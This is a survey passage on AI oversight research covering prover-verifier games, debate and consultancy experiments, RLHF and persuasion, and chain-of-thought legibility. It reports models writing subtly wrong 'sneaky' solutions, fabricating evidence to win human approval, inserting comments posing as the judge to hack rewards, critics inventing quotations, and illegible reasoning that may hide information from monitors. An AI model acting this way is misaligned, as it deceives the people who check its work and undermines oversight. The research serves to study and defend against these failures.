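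The size of the tax also depends on when training for correctness stops. The model that reached about 80% must have passed 60% earlier, and its solutions may still have been easy to check then. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they could have used an earlier version that was less accurate but more legible, though they knew of no principled way to decide when to stop. They tested people on solutions the model wrote after 3,000 and 7,000 steps of this training. Testing more versions would show how much better the game is than stopping early.

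### How weak the verifier can be

The training worked when the verifier had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. It became unstable with a verifier ten times smaller than the smallest of these. When asked for the age of Shawna's father, one prover trained with this smaller verifier wrote at length about defining "useful concepts" and then answered 385 dollars. The verifier was apparently too weak to tell this from a solution.

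A verifier as large as the prover didn't work either. The prover solved many problems, but its solutions were hard for people to judge, and the verifier didn't become harder to fool over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier very similar to itself. They also warn that better training settings might have helped at both extremes of verifier size.

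Among the verifier sizes that worked, larger verifiers were harder to fool. The researchers trained separate sneaky provers to attack them. After the first round of the game, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computing power. Some attacks on the verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power kept succeeding until the fourth round.

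These results concern verifiers that keep training on new attempts to fool them. *Trust but Verify* (2026) points out that a language model used as a verifier without further training may reject sound arguments and miss flawed ones on subjects near the limit of its competence. Human readers are in a similar position, since the contractors did not train on deceptive solutions. Nobody knows which size of verifier best represents a person with 45 seconds to check a solution.

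### Solutions written to mislead people

The 45-second study used wrong solutions that the models wrote while aiming for the right answer. Soundness is a stronger requirement because it also covers solutions written to deceive. The evidence on whether people can detect these sneaky solutions comes from an earlier pilot, in which ten contractors had one minute per solution. They caught a fairly high share of the sneaky ones, but that share fell from round to round.

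Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot may be flawed. The contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice could have made them better with the later solutions, or tiredness could have made them worse. Still, a plausible reason for the decline is that the errors became subtler. In the problem about Shawna's father, a sneaky solution from the first round multiplied 5 by 9 and got 36. A solution from the third round calculated Shawna's age as $3 \times 5$ instead of $3 \times 3$. All of its arithmetic is right, so a reader can find the mistake only by going back to the problem.

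If the decline is real, the training made the verifier harder to fool but also produced wrong solutions that people found easier to believe. The main study is good evidence that people can check a model rewarded for correct, convincing solutions, but not that they could check one rewarded for misleading them.

### Separating the solver from the translator

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had overestimated the tax. Their prover had to find the answer and justify it in the same text, so training it to write text that was easy to check may have limited its ability to think. They suggested that one model could solve the problem in whatever way worked best and another could turn the result into a readable justification.

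Kim and Lee built such a system. They trained a solver with an outcome reward, then froze its weights. A second model, the translator, reads the problem and the solver's text, then writes a solution for the verifier. The translator also has two roles. In the faithful role it must convince the verifier of the solver's answer, and in the sneaky role, of a wrong one. "Faithful" here means only that the translator's final answer matches the solver's, not that its text reflects how the solver found that answer.

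They also changed the definition of completeness so that the prover doesn't have to solve every problem, but the verifier must accept its solution whenever it is correct. A model can then be checkable even if it often gets the answer wrong, as long as the verifier rejects its wrong solutions.

The solver and translator were versions of Llama-2-7b-chat, and the verifier was the smaller Qwen2-1.5B. After eight rounds, Kim and Lee tested the system on 1,024 grade-school problems. They also trained a single prover with their own version of the ordinary game.

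| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator's answer matched the solver's in 99.8% of cases, and Kim and Lee conclude that their method avoids the legibility tax. But the translator is given the solver's final answer and instructed to end with it. Copying that answer is enough to keep the accuracy at 57%, so the accuracy is weak evidence that the solutions are checkable.

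Kim and Lee did not have people check the solutions. Their evidence that the solutions became easier to check is that the sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, and that the faithful translator's text generally became shorter and more structured. One of their samples shows why a shorter solution isn't always easier to check. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question is how many it lent in total. The translator's final version calculates $3 \times 42 = 126$ and then gives the answer as 168, leaving out the addition of 42 and 126, which the untrained translator had included.

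The sneaky translator's final version contains the same two steps and gives 126 as the answer. A reader can tell which solution is right only by working out the missing step. That is easy here, but in a harder problem the missing step could be the one the reader most needs.

The comparison with the ordinary game is also uneven. Its prover had to write the final proof immediately, while the translator could start from the solver's completed reasoning. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of the 35-point gap. To separate the two explanations, they would have to let a single prover reason privately before it writes its proof. The ordinary game also stopped after four rounds because the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful one's score. Both language models were small and already old in 2026, so a stronger prover might lose much less.

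With a translator, any remaining loss from making solutions easy to check would show up in the solutions that the verifier accepts. Suppose the solver is right on 57% of problems, but the translator can write an acceptable proof for only four-fifths of these. A user who relies only on accepted answers then gets a correct one on about 46% of problems, although the system's accuracy is still 57%. Kim and Lee don't report the share of their test problems that get a correct, accepted answer. It would test their claim better, especially alongside the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, because the translator has to argue for a wrong answer on the 43% of problems that the solver gets wrong.

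Even so, dividing the work is a sensible way to reduce the tax. A separate explainer may misdescribe the solver's reasoning, but that matters less here because a reader who can check every step of a proof doesn't need to know how the solver found the answer.

### Later evidence on accuracy and checkability

Kim and Lee partly replicated the original result. Their version of the ordinary game also produced a less accurate model than training for correctness did, but they used different models and a somewhat different reward, and they did not include a human test.

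*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) looks for a similar conflict in 12 existing models. The researchers collected about 84,000 pieces of reasoning on mathematics, science and logic problems. They gave two much weaker models increasingly long openings of each piece and measured how often those models could finish the problem correctly.

More accurate models tended to write reasoning that helped the weaker models less, but the correlation was weak, at −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12 models, ranked second to last in usefulness. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked first and was also among the three most accurate, so a highly accurate model can still write reasoning that a weaker model can use.

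The 12 models differ in size, design and training data, so the correlation doesn't show that training for accuracy made the reasoning less useful. The test also had the weaker models continue correct reasoning rather than detect errors, so it didn't measure checkability itself. Roytburg and colleagues did find that weak models could more easily verify reasoning that scored well on the test in mathematics and logic, but the link was weaker for questions that depend on facts.

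Training with a verifier can also improve performance directly. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a language model trained to write mathematical proofs, with a second trained model that judges them and supplies the reward. The proof writer also learns to find and fix problems in its own work before submitting it. An answer key isn't enough to judge a proof, so the reward for results has to come from checking the text. Training to win and training to explain therefore overlap much more here than in word problems, though a proof that satisfies a strong judge may still be too hard for a weaker one to check.

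### Proofs in which the verifier asks questions

In all the games described so far, the prover sends one message and the verifier decides. This limits which claims the verifier can check. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) compares several games using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve or check them. A game with one message corresponds to the class NP, which contains problems whose yes answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. If the verifier can ask a series of questions, the game corresponds to PSPACE, which includes all of NP and is widely believed to be much larger.

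A standard example uses graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. Suppose a prover claims that two graphs are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. Nobody knows how to write a short proof for every such pair. But the verifier can secretly pick one graph at random, shuffle its labels and ask the prover which one it was. If the graphs are different, a sufficiently powerful prover can always tell. If they are the same, it can only guess, and its chance of guessing right in ten repeated tests is 1 in 1,024. After ten right answers, the verifier is almost certain that the claim is true, but it has no written proof to show anyone else.

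Hammond and Adam-Day also show that the guarantee for the one-message game depends on restrictive assumptions, such as that the prover always sends the same message for the same question. Without these assumptions, a stable outcome may not be complete and sound. Their own game, which allows several messages, has such a guarantee, but only if training minimises the verifier's worst-case error instead of its average error. Minimising worst-case error is much harder, and their experiments only approximate it.

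In one experiment, GPT-4o was the prover and GPT-4o-mini was the verifier, which had to decide whether short programs met their specifications. Half of the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. Every version of the game made the verifier somewhat more accurate than training it alone, and the versions with questions helped most, improving accuracy by around 11%. Part of this advantage may come from a weak baseline, because the verifier trained alone also became much more accurate when the researchers changed the training procedure to stop it from rejecting too many programs.

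The experiment tests only how much the conversation helps the verifier. It doesn't measure a legibility tax, because the prover argued about existing programs and didn't have to write them. In debate, a related setup, two provers argue for opposite answers, so the verifier hears an opponent's objections as well as asking its own questions.

Current models still often fail to complete such proofs. In *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework*, Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave language models 100 true claims to prove to a computer program within a time limit. The models could write and run code. Over three runs, GPT-5.6-Sol proved an average of 25 of the 36 claims that needed a single message and 21 of the 40 that needed a conversation. The other 24 claims used formal proof checkers and similar tools.

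Shu and colleagues also examined one set of attempts at the 40 conversations. In eight of them, GPT-5.6-Sol found the right method but failed to deliver a proof that the verifier accepted, for example because it made a mistake in the exchange or ran out of time. The verifiers were fixed programs with almost no chance of accepting a false claim, so this problem is separate from the legibility tax.

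## Arguments trained to persuade a judge

Kirchner and colleagues had an answer key, so they could reward their helpful prover for solutions that were both correct and convincing. Many questions have no answer key, so developers can reward only the arguments a judge accepts. This trains the model to win over the judge, and an argument for a wrong answer earns the full reward if it succeeds.

An argument is persuasive if the judge accepts its conclusion, and informative if it makes the judge right more often. Suppose an adviser handles questions with two possible answers, arguing for the right one half of the time and the wrong one the other half. Let $a$ be the share of right answers that the judge accepts and $b$ the share of wrong ones. Then

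$$\text{persuasiveness} = \frac{a+b}{2}, \qquad \text{judge's accuracy} = \frac{a+(1-b)}{2}.$$

If $a = 0.7$ and $b = 0.3$, the adviser wins half the time and the judge is right 70% of the time. If practice raises $a$ to 0.9 and $b$ to 0.8, the adviser wins 85% of the time, but the judge is right only 55% of the time. If the adviser always wins, the judge is right 50% of the time, no better than a coin toss.

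### Giving the adviser an opponent

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a contest between two AI systems. Both answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A person then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The contest is zero-sum, so each system has a reason to expose weaknesses in the other's argument. The proposal assumes that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, the best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) examines when the most convincing answer is also the most accurate.

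In one example, two systems debate where someone should go on holiday. One suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge hears just one of many possible lines of argument, but each step is the best reply a strong opponent could find. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go. A novice can't judge a move by AlphaZero, but can let another copy answer it, watch the game to the end and count the score.

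A short debate can also settle a claim that is too large for the judge to check. Suppose a debater claims that there are 78,500 prime numbers below a million, when there are 78,498. The debater must then give separate counts for the numbers below and above 500,000. At least one must be wrong, so the opponent points to it and the debater has to split it again. After about 20 splits, a single number is left, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. With perfect players and a suitable judge, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the large class that also describes games in which a verifier asks a series of questions.

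Irving and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that could recognise 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels. In the debate, an honest player and a liar each named a digit and took turns choosing which pixels to show the judge. The honest player won on 88.9% of the images, even against the most successful lie for each image. That fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to commit to one digit. Debaters who use words can also misdescribe the evidence, which the liar in this experiment couldn't do because it could only reveal real pixels.

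The researchers hoped that debaters would be about as capable as systems trained without any restriction, because the rules don't limit how a debater finds its answer. They also worried that people might reject a true argument that conflicts with what they already believe.

### Debates about a story the judge can't read

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested debate with people in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. The questions were about science-fiction stories and came from QuALITY, a collection of hard reading-comprehension questions. The debaters, most of them from a university debating team, could read the story. The judge could read only the passages of it that the debaters quoted, but could ask questions.

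For comparison, Michael and colleagues used consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an answer chosen at random and the judge asks questions. The consultant could write twice as much per turn as each debater, so the judge could receive the same amount of text in both conditions. The researchers also repeated both conditions with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and consultants.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as advisers and both people and language models as judges. The table shows how often the judges were right.

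| Study | Advisers | Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 88% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Language model | 76% | 54% |

In Khan and colleagues' study, people were right 60% of the time and the language model 48% when they saw only the question and the two answers.

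Michael and colleagues' results suggest that more skilled advisers help the judge in a debate but mislead the judge in a consultancy. When people replaced GPT-4 as advisers, the judge's accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debate and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancy, though neither change was statistically significant. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4, which was bad at defending wrong answers.

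Michael and colleagues also directly measured how much information each exchange conveyed to the judge. If the judge gives the right answer a probability of $p_0$ before the exchange and $p_1$ after it, the exchange has conveyed $\log_2(p_1/p_0)$ bits, so an exchange that moves the judge from 50% to certainty conveys one bit. Human debates conveyed an average of 0.09 bits per round, and the other three conditions conveyed 0.01 or less. Consultants quoted more of the story than debaters did, but the judges had less reason to trust what the consultants said about it. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a wrong judgement, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

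Khan and colleagues varied persuasiveness more systematically. They had a model write several versions of each argument, and a second model picked the one it expected to convince the judge. Choosing from more versions made the advisers more persuasive without any training. The researchers then held a tournament between 20 debaters and gave each one two Elo ratings, one for arguing right answers and one for arguing wrong ones.

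More persuasive debaters had a larger advantage when arguing for the right answer, so judges became more accurate. By the Elo formula, 76% accuracy corresponds to an advantage of about 200 points for the right side. Selecting consultants for persuasiveness in the same way helped wrong answers more than right ones, and judges became less accurate. Persuasiveness is therefore weak evidence that an argument is informative unless someone has had the chance to answer it.

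This result also depended on evidence that the debaters couldn't forge. A program marked genuine quotations from the story, and the judge was told to trust only those.

### Debates in which nothing is hidden

Unlike the judge, the debaters in these experiments had read the story, so debate may have helped mainly by showing the judge the relevant passages. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, programming and logic, where a weak judge could see the whole problem. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the 2024 paper found smaller gains over consultancy. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that when no information was hidden from the judge, debate did not significantly outperform asking the weak judge directly.

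Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps such a judge. In their version, one model proposes a solution and a critic agrees or disagrees with it, so neither has to defend an answer it considers wrong. They tested five pairs, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge, on programming problems and visual puzzles. Compared with consultancy, debate improved the judge's score for telling right solutions from wrong ones by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no clear difference in the other two.

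In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise its objections without checking them. Debate helped mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong solutions. Further rounds after the first criticism made no measurable difference. The researchers acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but the conditions make sense because a judge can't learn much from a critic who knows no more than the judge does.

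In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people on ten little-known subjects in science and technology. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. By design, about half the participants began with a false belief about the subject. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% afterwards. In the consultancy condition it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

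The debates therefore seem to have corrected some mistakes, but the final accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also started lower, which left more room for improvement. Carro and colleagues report that the benefit carried over to related claims the debaters hadn't discussed, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. But the p-value was 1.0, so this result is no evidence that the participants learned anything they could use elsewhere.

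Language models benefited less consistently than people did as judges. In one set of tests, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after a debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance. Both models were right much more often than the people were before the debate, so they had less room to improve.

### Rewarding human approval

Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst-case version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), because one adviser tries to win the approval of a person who may be unable to tell whether the answer is right. Ordinary RLHF doesn't assign the model a wrong answer to defend. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it makes models misleading anyway.

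The researchers trained one language model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the stories, the reward came from a model that predicted human judgements. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests available, because students in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. The researchers then asked 35 people to judge the answers, with 3 minutes for each, and 10 students to judge the programs, with 10 minutes for each. The evaluators could read the story or run the program.

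| Task | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong judgements before training | Wrong judgements after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward based on general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Stories, reward based on judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models' accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. In the second case, people's wrong judgements rose much more than their approval did. Since accuracy hardly changed, people must have rejected more right answers as well as accepted more wrong ones. The training had made the arguments more persuasive but less informative.

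Evaluators reported that the trained model invented evidence or chose it selectively from the stories. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but avoided the errors people usually look for, though nobody had instructed either model to mislead.

The size of the effect probably depends on the conditions. People had only three minutes to check an answer against a story of several thousand words, and the researchers designed the reward for programs to imitate superficial checking. People with more time would probably catch more errors. Still, raters in ordinary training also work under time limits, and a reward based on their approval will favour any mistake they regularly miss.

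### Training debaters

The debaters in the early experiments were people or finished models, so the results didn't show what would happen if models were trained to win debates. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained models by having them debate copies of themselves on the QuALITY questions. This made the judge more accurate, whereas an earlier attempt by another researcher had produced no significant gain.

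*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether debate training also leads to better answers. One copy of a Gemini model solves a difficult mathematics problem and another copy criticises the solution. A weaker judge model, which doesn't change during training, reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. If $r$ is the share of votes for the solver, the solver's reward is $r$ and the critic's is $1-r$. The researchers also trained one solver with the same judge but no critic, and another with a reward based on the known answers.

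| Reward for the solver | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge's approval, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge's approval after a debate | 74.7% |
| Outcome reward | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the judge's approval and the outcome reward. The remaining 2.6 points roughly measure the loss from rewarding victory in a debate instead of a correct answer. Only half of the debate training went to the solver, and Kenton and colleagues don't know why its accuracy stopped rising. The outcome reward isn't available where nobody knows the answers.

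After the peak, the solver trained without a critic kept earning more reward while its accuracy fell, because it had learned to fool the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments written as if they came from the judge or the critic. With a critic, the solver's accuracy stayed close to its peak. A developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so this stability may matter more than the two extra points.

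The critic's own arguments were much less admirable. It learned to point out skipped steps, which could help the judge, but also to complain about ambiguous wording in the problem. Late in training, it rarely conceded, even when told to confirm correct solutions. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate. The researchers therefore limited criticisms to 150 words, which also left less room to explain a subtle error. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution.

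So debate training produced better solutions, but not a critic that a student could trust. The solver improved because its solutions had to withstand the critic's attacks, which can make a solver more careful even when they are unfair.

Another of their experiments suggests that a model may recognise the truth but struggle to convince a weaker judge. The researchers rewarded one critic for giving the correct verdict on a solution, and it learned to do so accurately. They rewarded another for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge changed its verdict too rarely or too inconsistently to give the critic a useful signal.

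It is unclear whether the critic has to be trained. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training in 2026 by sampling many solutions to each of 28 questions and favouring those that the judge preferred. On programming problems, stronger selection without a critic raised the solver's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic prevented this, but selecting the most effective criticisms made no measurable difference. By contrast, Kenton and colleagues got no benefit from critics that didn't train alongside the solver. Arcadia's selection may have been too weak to produce solutions that an untrained critic couldn't handle, since it could choose only among solutions that the original model wrote.

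### Errors that neither debater can find

In the debate about prime numbers, the opponent has to know at each step which count is wrong. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported from experiments with human debaters that a dishonest debater can often make an argument whose error neither side can find. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

A simplified version of their example uses RSA-2048, a published number with 617 digits. A quick test proves that it isn't prime, but nobody knows its factors. If a number isn't prime, it has a prime factor no larger than its square root. A dishonest debater can therefore argue that RSA-2048 is prime by claiming that it has no prime factor below some number $X$ and none between $X$ and the square root. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which without finding out where the factors are.

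The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof, claiming that one of its steps must be wrong without being able to say which. The judge then sees two long arguments, and each debater says the other's contains an error. Checking a few steps won't help much, because if an argument has 1,000 steps and one error, ten randomly chosen steps will include the error only 1% of the time.

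Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to recognise this particular trick. But for all the physics questions they were studying, they could construct arguments that they couldn't distinguish from honest ones. The debater chooses a claim that would support the desired answer and has about an even chance of being true if that answer is wrong, then supports it with another claim of the same kind, and so on. After enough repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough plausible falsehoods to support the answer.

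The problem also affects honest experts. Barnes and Christiano point out that an expert can be justifiably confident from experience but unable to write down an argument that a layperson could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* similarly notes that a short calculation by an AI system may become impossibly long in a form that people can judge. A chess engine's evaluation could be an example, if the only argument for it that a person can check is an enormous tree of moves.

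*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, proposes rules under which the opponent doesn't have to find the error. As Guan and Hou (2026) describe them in *When Debate Fails*, the prover breaks its claim into smaller claims and an estimator gives each one a probability. The prover then picks the claim whose probability it thinks is most wrong, and the process repeats until a trusted judge can check what is left. In the RSA-2048 example, the estimator can give both steps 50%, and the prover can't gain from this because it doesn't know which one is true either.

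The guarantee holds only if small changes in these probabilities don't greatly change the probability of the main claim. A long proof may not meet this condition. Suppose a sound proof has 1,000 steps, all necessary, and a cautious estimator gives each a 99.9% chance of being right. If the steps are independent, the whole proof has only a 37% chance of being right, so the estimator would wrongly rate it as more likely false than true.

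Guan and Hou trained small language models, with one to eight billion parameters, to follow these rules on the QuALITY questions, but the models didn't learn to do it. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and its prover's behaviour hardly changed. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support.

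Guan and Hou say that scale alone doesn't explain the failure, and blame a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what training teaches. Their experiment can't establish this, because the models were small and the debates short. They also didn't measure whether the prover hid errors. The rules are designed to stop a clever prover from cheating, so they can't be tested on one that can't yet break a claim into relevant parts. Guan and Hou say that their results don't refute the method.

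### Chess players with dishonest advisers

Chess is another way to test persuasion, because a player who follows bad advice eventually gets a worse position. In 2020 Miller and colleagues proposed using chess to study AI "oracles", which only give advice. Some oracles would have the goal of making the player win and others of making the player lose, and the player wouldn't know which kind was giving the advice.

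*Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes a version that members of the online forum LessWrong played with human advisers. In the first game, the player had three advisers and faced the chess program Komodo 12. Zane was honest, and the other two advisers were trying to make the player lose. The roles were random and secret, so the player had to judge the advisers by their arguments and by how the game developed.

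This arrangement separates persuasiveness from informativeness. An adviser's persuasiveness is the share of its recommended moves that the player adopts. Its advice is informative if the player does better with it than without it, and a strong engine can check each recommendation after the game. But *Deception Chess* reports on a single game, so it can't show how often deception succeeds.

The setting is also harder for the listener than an ordinary debate. A dishonest adviser can recommend good moves for most of the game, earn the player's trust, and lie only in the decisive position. Because two of the three advisers are dishonest, following the majority doesn't protect the player either.

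Kurvers, Hertz and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic disinformation outperforms honesty in competition for social influence*, used game theory to show that an adviser whom people are ignoring can gain influence by giving misleading advice. In experiments, an adviser who used this strategy swayed people more successfully than an honest one. Pairs who could talk to each other and groups that decided by majority also followed the dishonest adviser.

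Irving and colleagues had suggested that majority votes might correct for judges' biases. Carro and colleagues tested groups of judges after debates between AI systems. Among human judges, weighted voting worked best, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Groups may therefore be better at judging two sides that answer each other than at choosing whom to trust, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to settle this.

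## Readable reasoning in models rewarded for correct answers

In debates and prover-verifier games, the reward depends on how a judge or verifier evaluates the text. Reasoning models are language models that have learned to write a long chain of thought before they answer, and their developers usually reward only the answer. A chain of thought in plain English then gets the same reward as one in a shorthand that only the model can read, if both lead to the same answer.

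### Text as working memory

A language model passes each piece of text through a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of calculation before it writes the next piece. To solve a hard problem, which needs more steps, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them later, much as a person uses scratch paper. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) use this limit to argue that if a model solves a hard enough task, the necessary reasoning must be somewhere in the text.

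Scratch notes only have to be useful to whoever wrote them. If the developer limits the length of the reasoning, abbreviations even become an advantage. Training can also reinforce odd wording by accident. Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common training method, has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

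With two correct attempts out of eight, each correct one gets 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes everything in the correct attempts more likely, including any meaningless phrases they happen to contain. Over many problems, these accidental effects should mostly cancel out, but some may become habits.

There are also reasons for the text to stay readable. The model first learned to write from human text, so it continues ordinary language best, and developers often penalise it for moving far from its starting point. But this isn't guaranteed to last. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call readable reasoning a fragile opportunity. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several threats to it. One is that the same network writes both the reasoning and the answer, so rewarding the answer can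 change how the network reasons.

### DeepSeek's reward for using one language

The best-known case of drift comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues describe how they trained a model called R1-Zero. They started with a general language model and rewarded it for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right places, without giving it human examples of reasoning to imitate. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to over 70%, but its reasoning was hard to read and often mixed English with Chinese.

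For the next model, R1, the researchers started with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and added a language-consistency reward during reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words of the chain of thought in the target language}}{\text{all words of the chain of thought}}.$$

A chain of thought with 900 English words and 100 Chinese words would score 0.9 if the target language were English. The researchers added this score to the reward for a correct answer.

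DeepSeek tested the language reward by training a smaller model with and without it. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. With it, the language stayed consistent, performance in mathematics was about the same, and performance in programming fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer reasoning they can read.

This loss in performance is much smaller than the legibility tax that Kirchner and colleagues measured, but the requirement is also much weaker. A chain of random English words would earn the full language reward. The experiment shows that keeping a model to one language reduces performance only slightly, but it doesn't show how much performance would drop if the reasoning also had to be easy to follow.

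### How often reasoning is illegible

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) examined 14 models. R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, often wrote passages in their reasoning that mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters, then gave the final answer in coherent prose. The reasoning of Anthropic's Claude models was more legible. Among models trained in the same way, larger ones tended to be less legible, and legibility declined as the questions got harder.

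To test whether the models needed the illegible text, Jose also cut their reasoning off at a legibility threshold and had them answer from what was left. Accuracy fell by 53%.

So the models needed something that came after the cut. But the cut removes the rest of the calculation along with the strange wording, and a model might do just as badly after losing an equally long stretch of clear prose. The drop therefore doesn't show that illegible reasoning works better than a readable version of the same steps. A researcher could test this by translating the strange passages into plain language and letting the model continue from the translation.

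Jose considers several explanations. The text might carry information in a code (steganography), it might be a functionless leftover from earlier training (vestigial tokens), or it might be some other by-product of training. The exact wording would matter only in the first case. An intermediate possibility is that the model needs the extra calculation that each new piece of text allows, whatever the words are.

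Emmons and colleagues got a very different result for R1. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, grade chains of thought from 0 to 4 on two scales. *Legibility* is whether the person who asked the question could follow the text. A 0 means the text is gibberish or in the wrong language, a 2 means some parts make sense and others don't, and a 4 means everything is easy to follow. *Coverage* is whether the text contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the same answer. A complete proof in a foreign language scores 0 for legibility but can score 4 for coverage.

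They graded only correct answers to difficult questions. On easy questions the model may not need its chain of thought, and a confused chain that ends in a wrong answer reflects the model's ability more than its clarity. The table shows average scores as a percentage of the maximum.

| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9 | 97.9 |
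| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.7 | 96.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2 | 98.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.3 | 95.3 |

No chain scored below 2 for legibility, so R1's average means that at most about 3% of its chains were less than perfectly legible. R1 occasionally switched to Chinese despite the language reward. Where coverage was incomplete, the chain sometimes left out most of the calculation or never mentioned the model's final solution.

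These scores are hard to reconcile with Jose's finding that R1's reasoning was often illegible. Emmons and colleagues left out wrong answers, which are probably more common on the questions where Jose found the worst text. The grader is unlikely to have missed gibberish. When the researchers tested it on chains in which they had replaced words with nonsense, or imitated the strange style of reasoning that earlier researchers had reported, legibility fell to 50% or less. The two studies therefore probably collected different text, but it isn't clear why.

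Neither score measures faithfulness. Both are so close to the maximum that they can reveal a decline but are of little use for ranking good models.

### Rewarding reasoning that other models can continue

DeepSeek's language reward depends only on the words used. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents REMUL, a method that instead rewards a model, the speaker, when other models, the listeners, can pick up its reasoning partway through and reach the same answer.

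The speaker first solves a problem. A program cuts its chain of thought after 25%, 50% and 75% of the lines and gives each opening to three different listener models of about the same size as the speaker. Each listener finishes the reasoning without seeing the speaker's answer $a$. If $a_j^i$ is the answer that listener $i$ reaches from opening $j$, the reward is the number of matches:

$$r_{\text{match}} = \sum_{i=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3} \mathbf{1}[a_j^i = a].$$

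The maximum is 9, and the answer doesn't have to be right. A wrong answer that every listener reaches earns more than a right one that only some of them reach.

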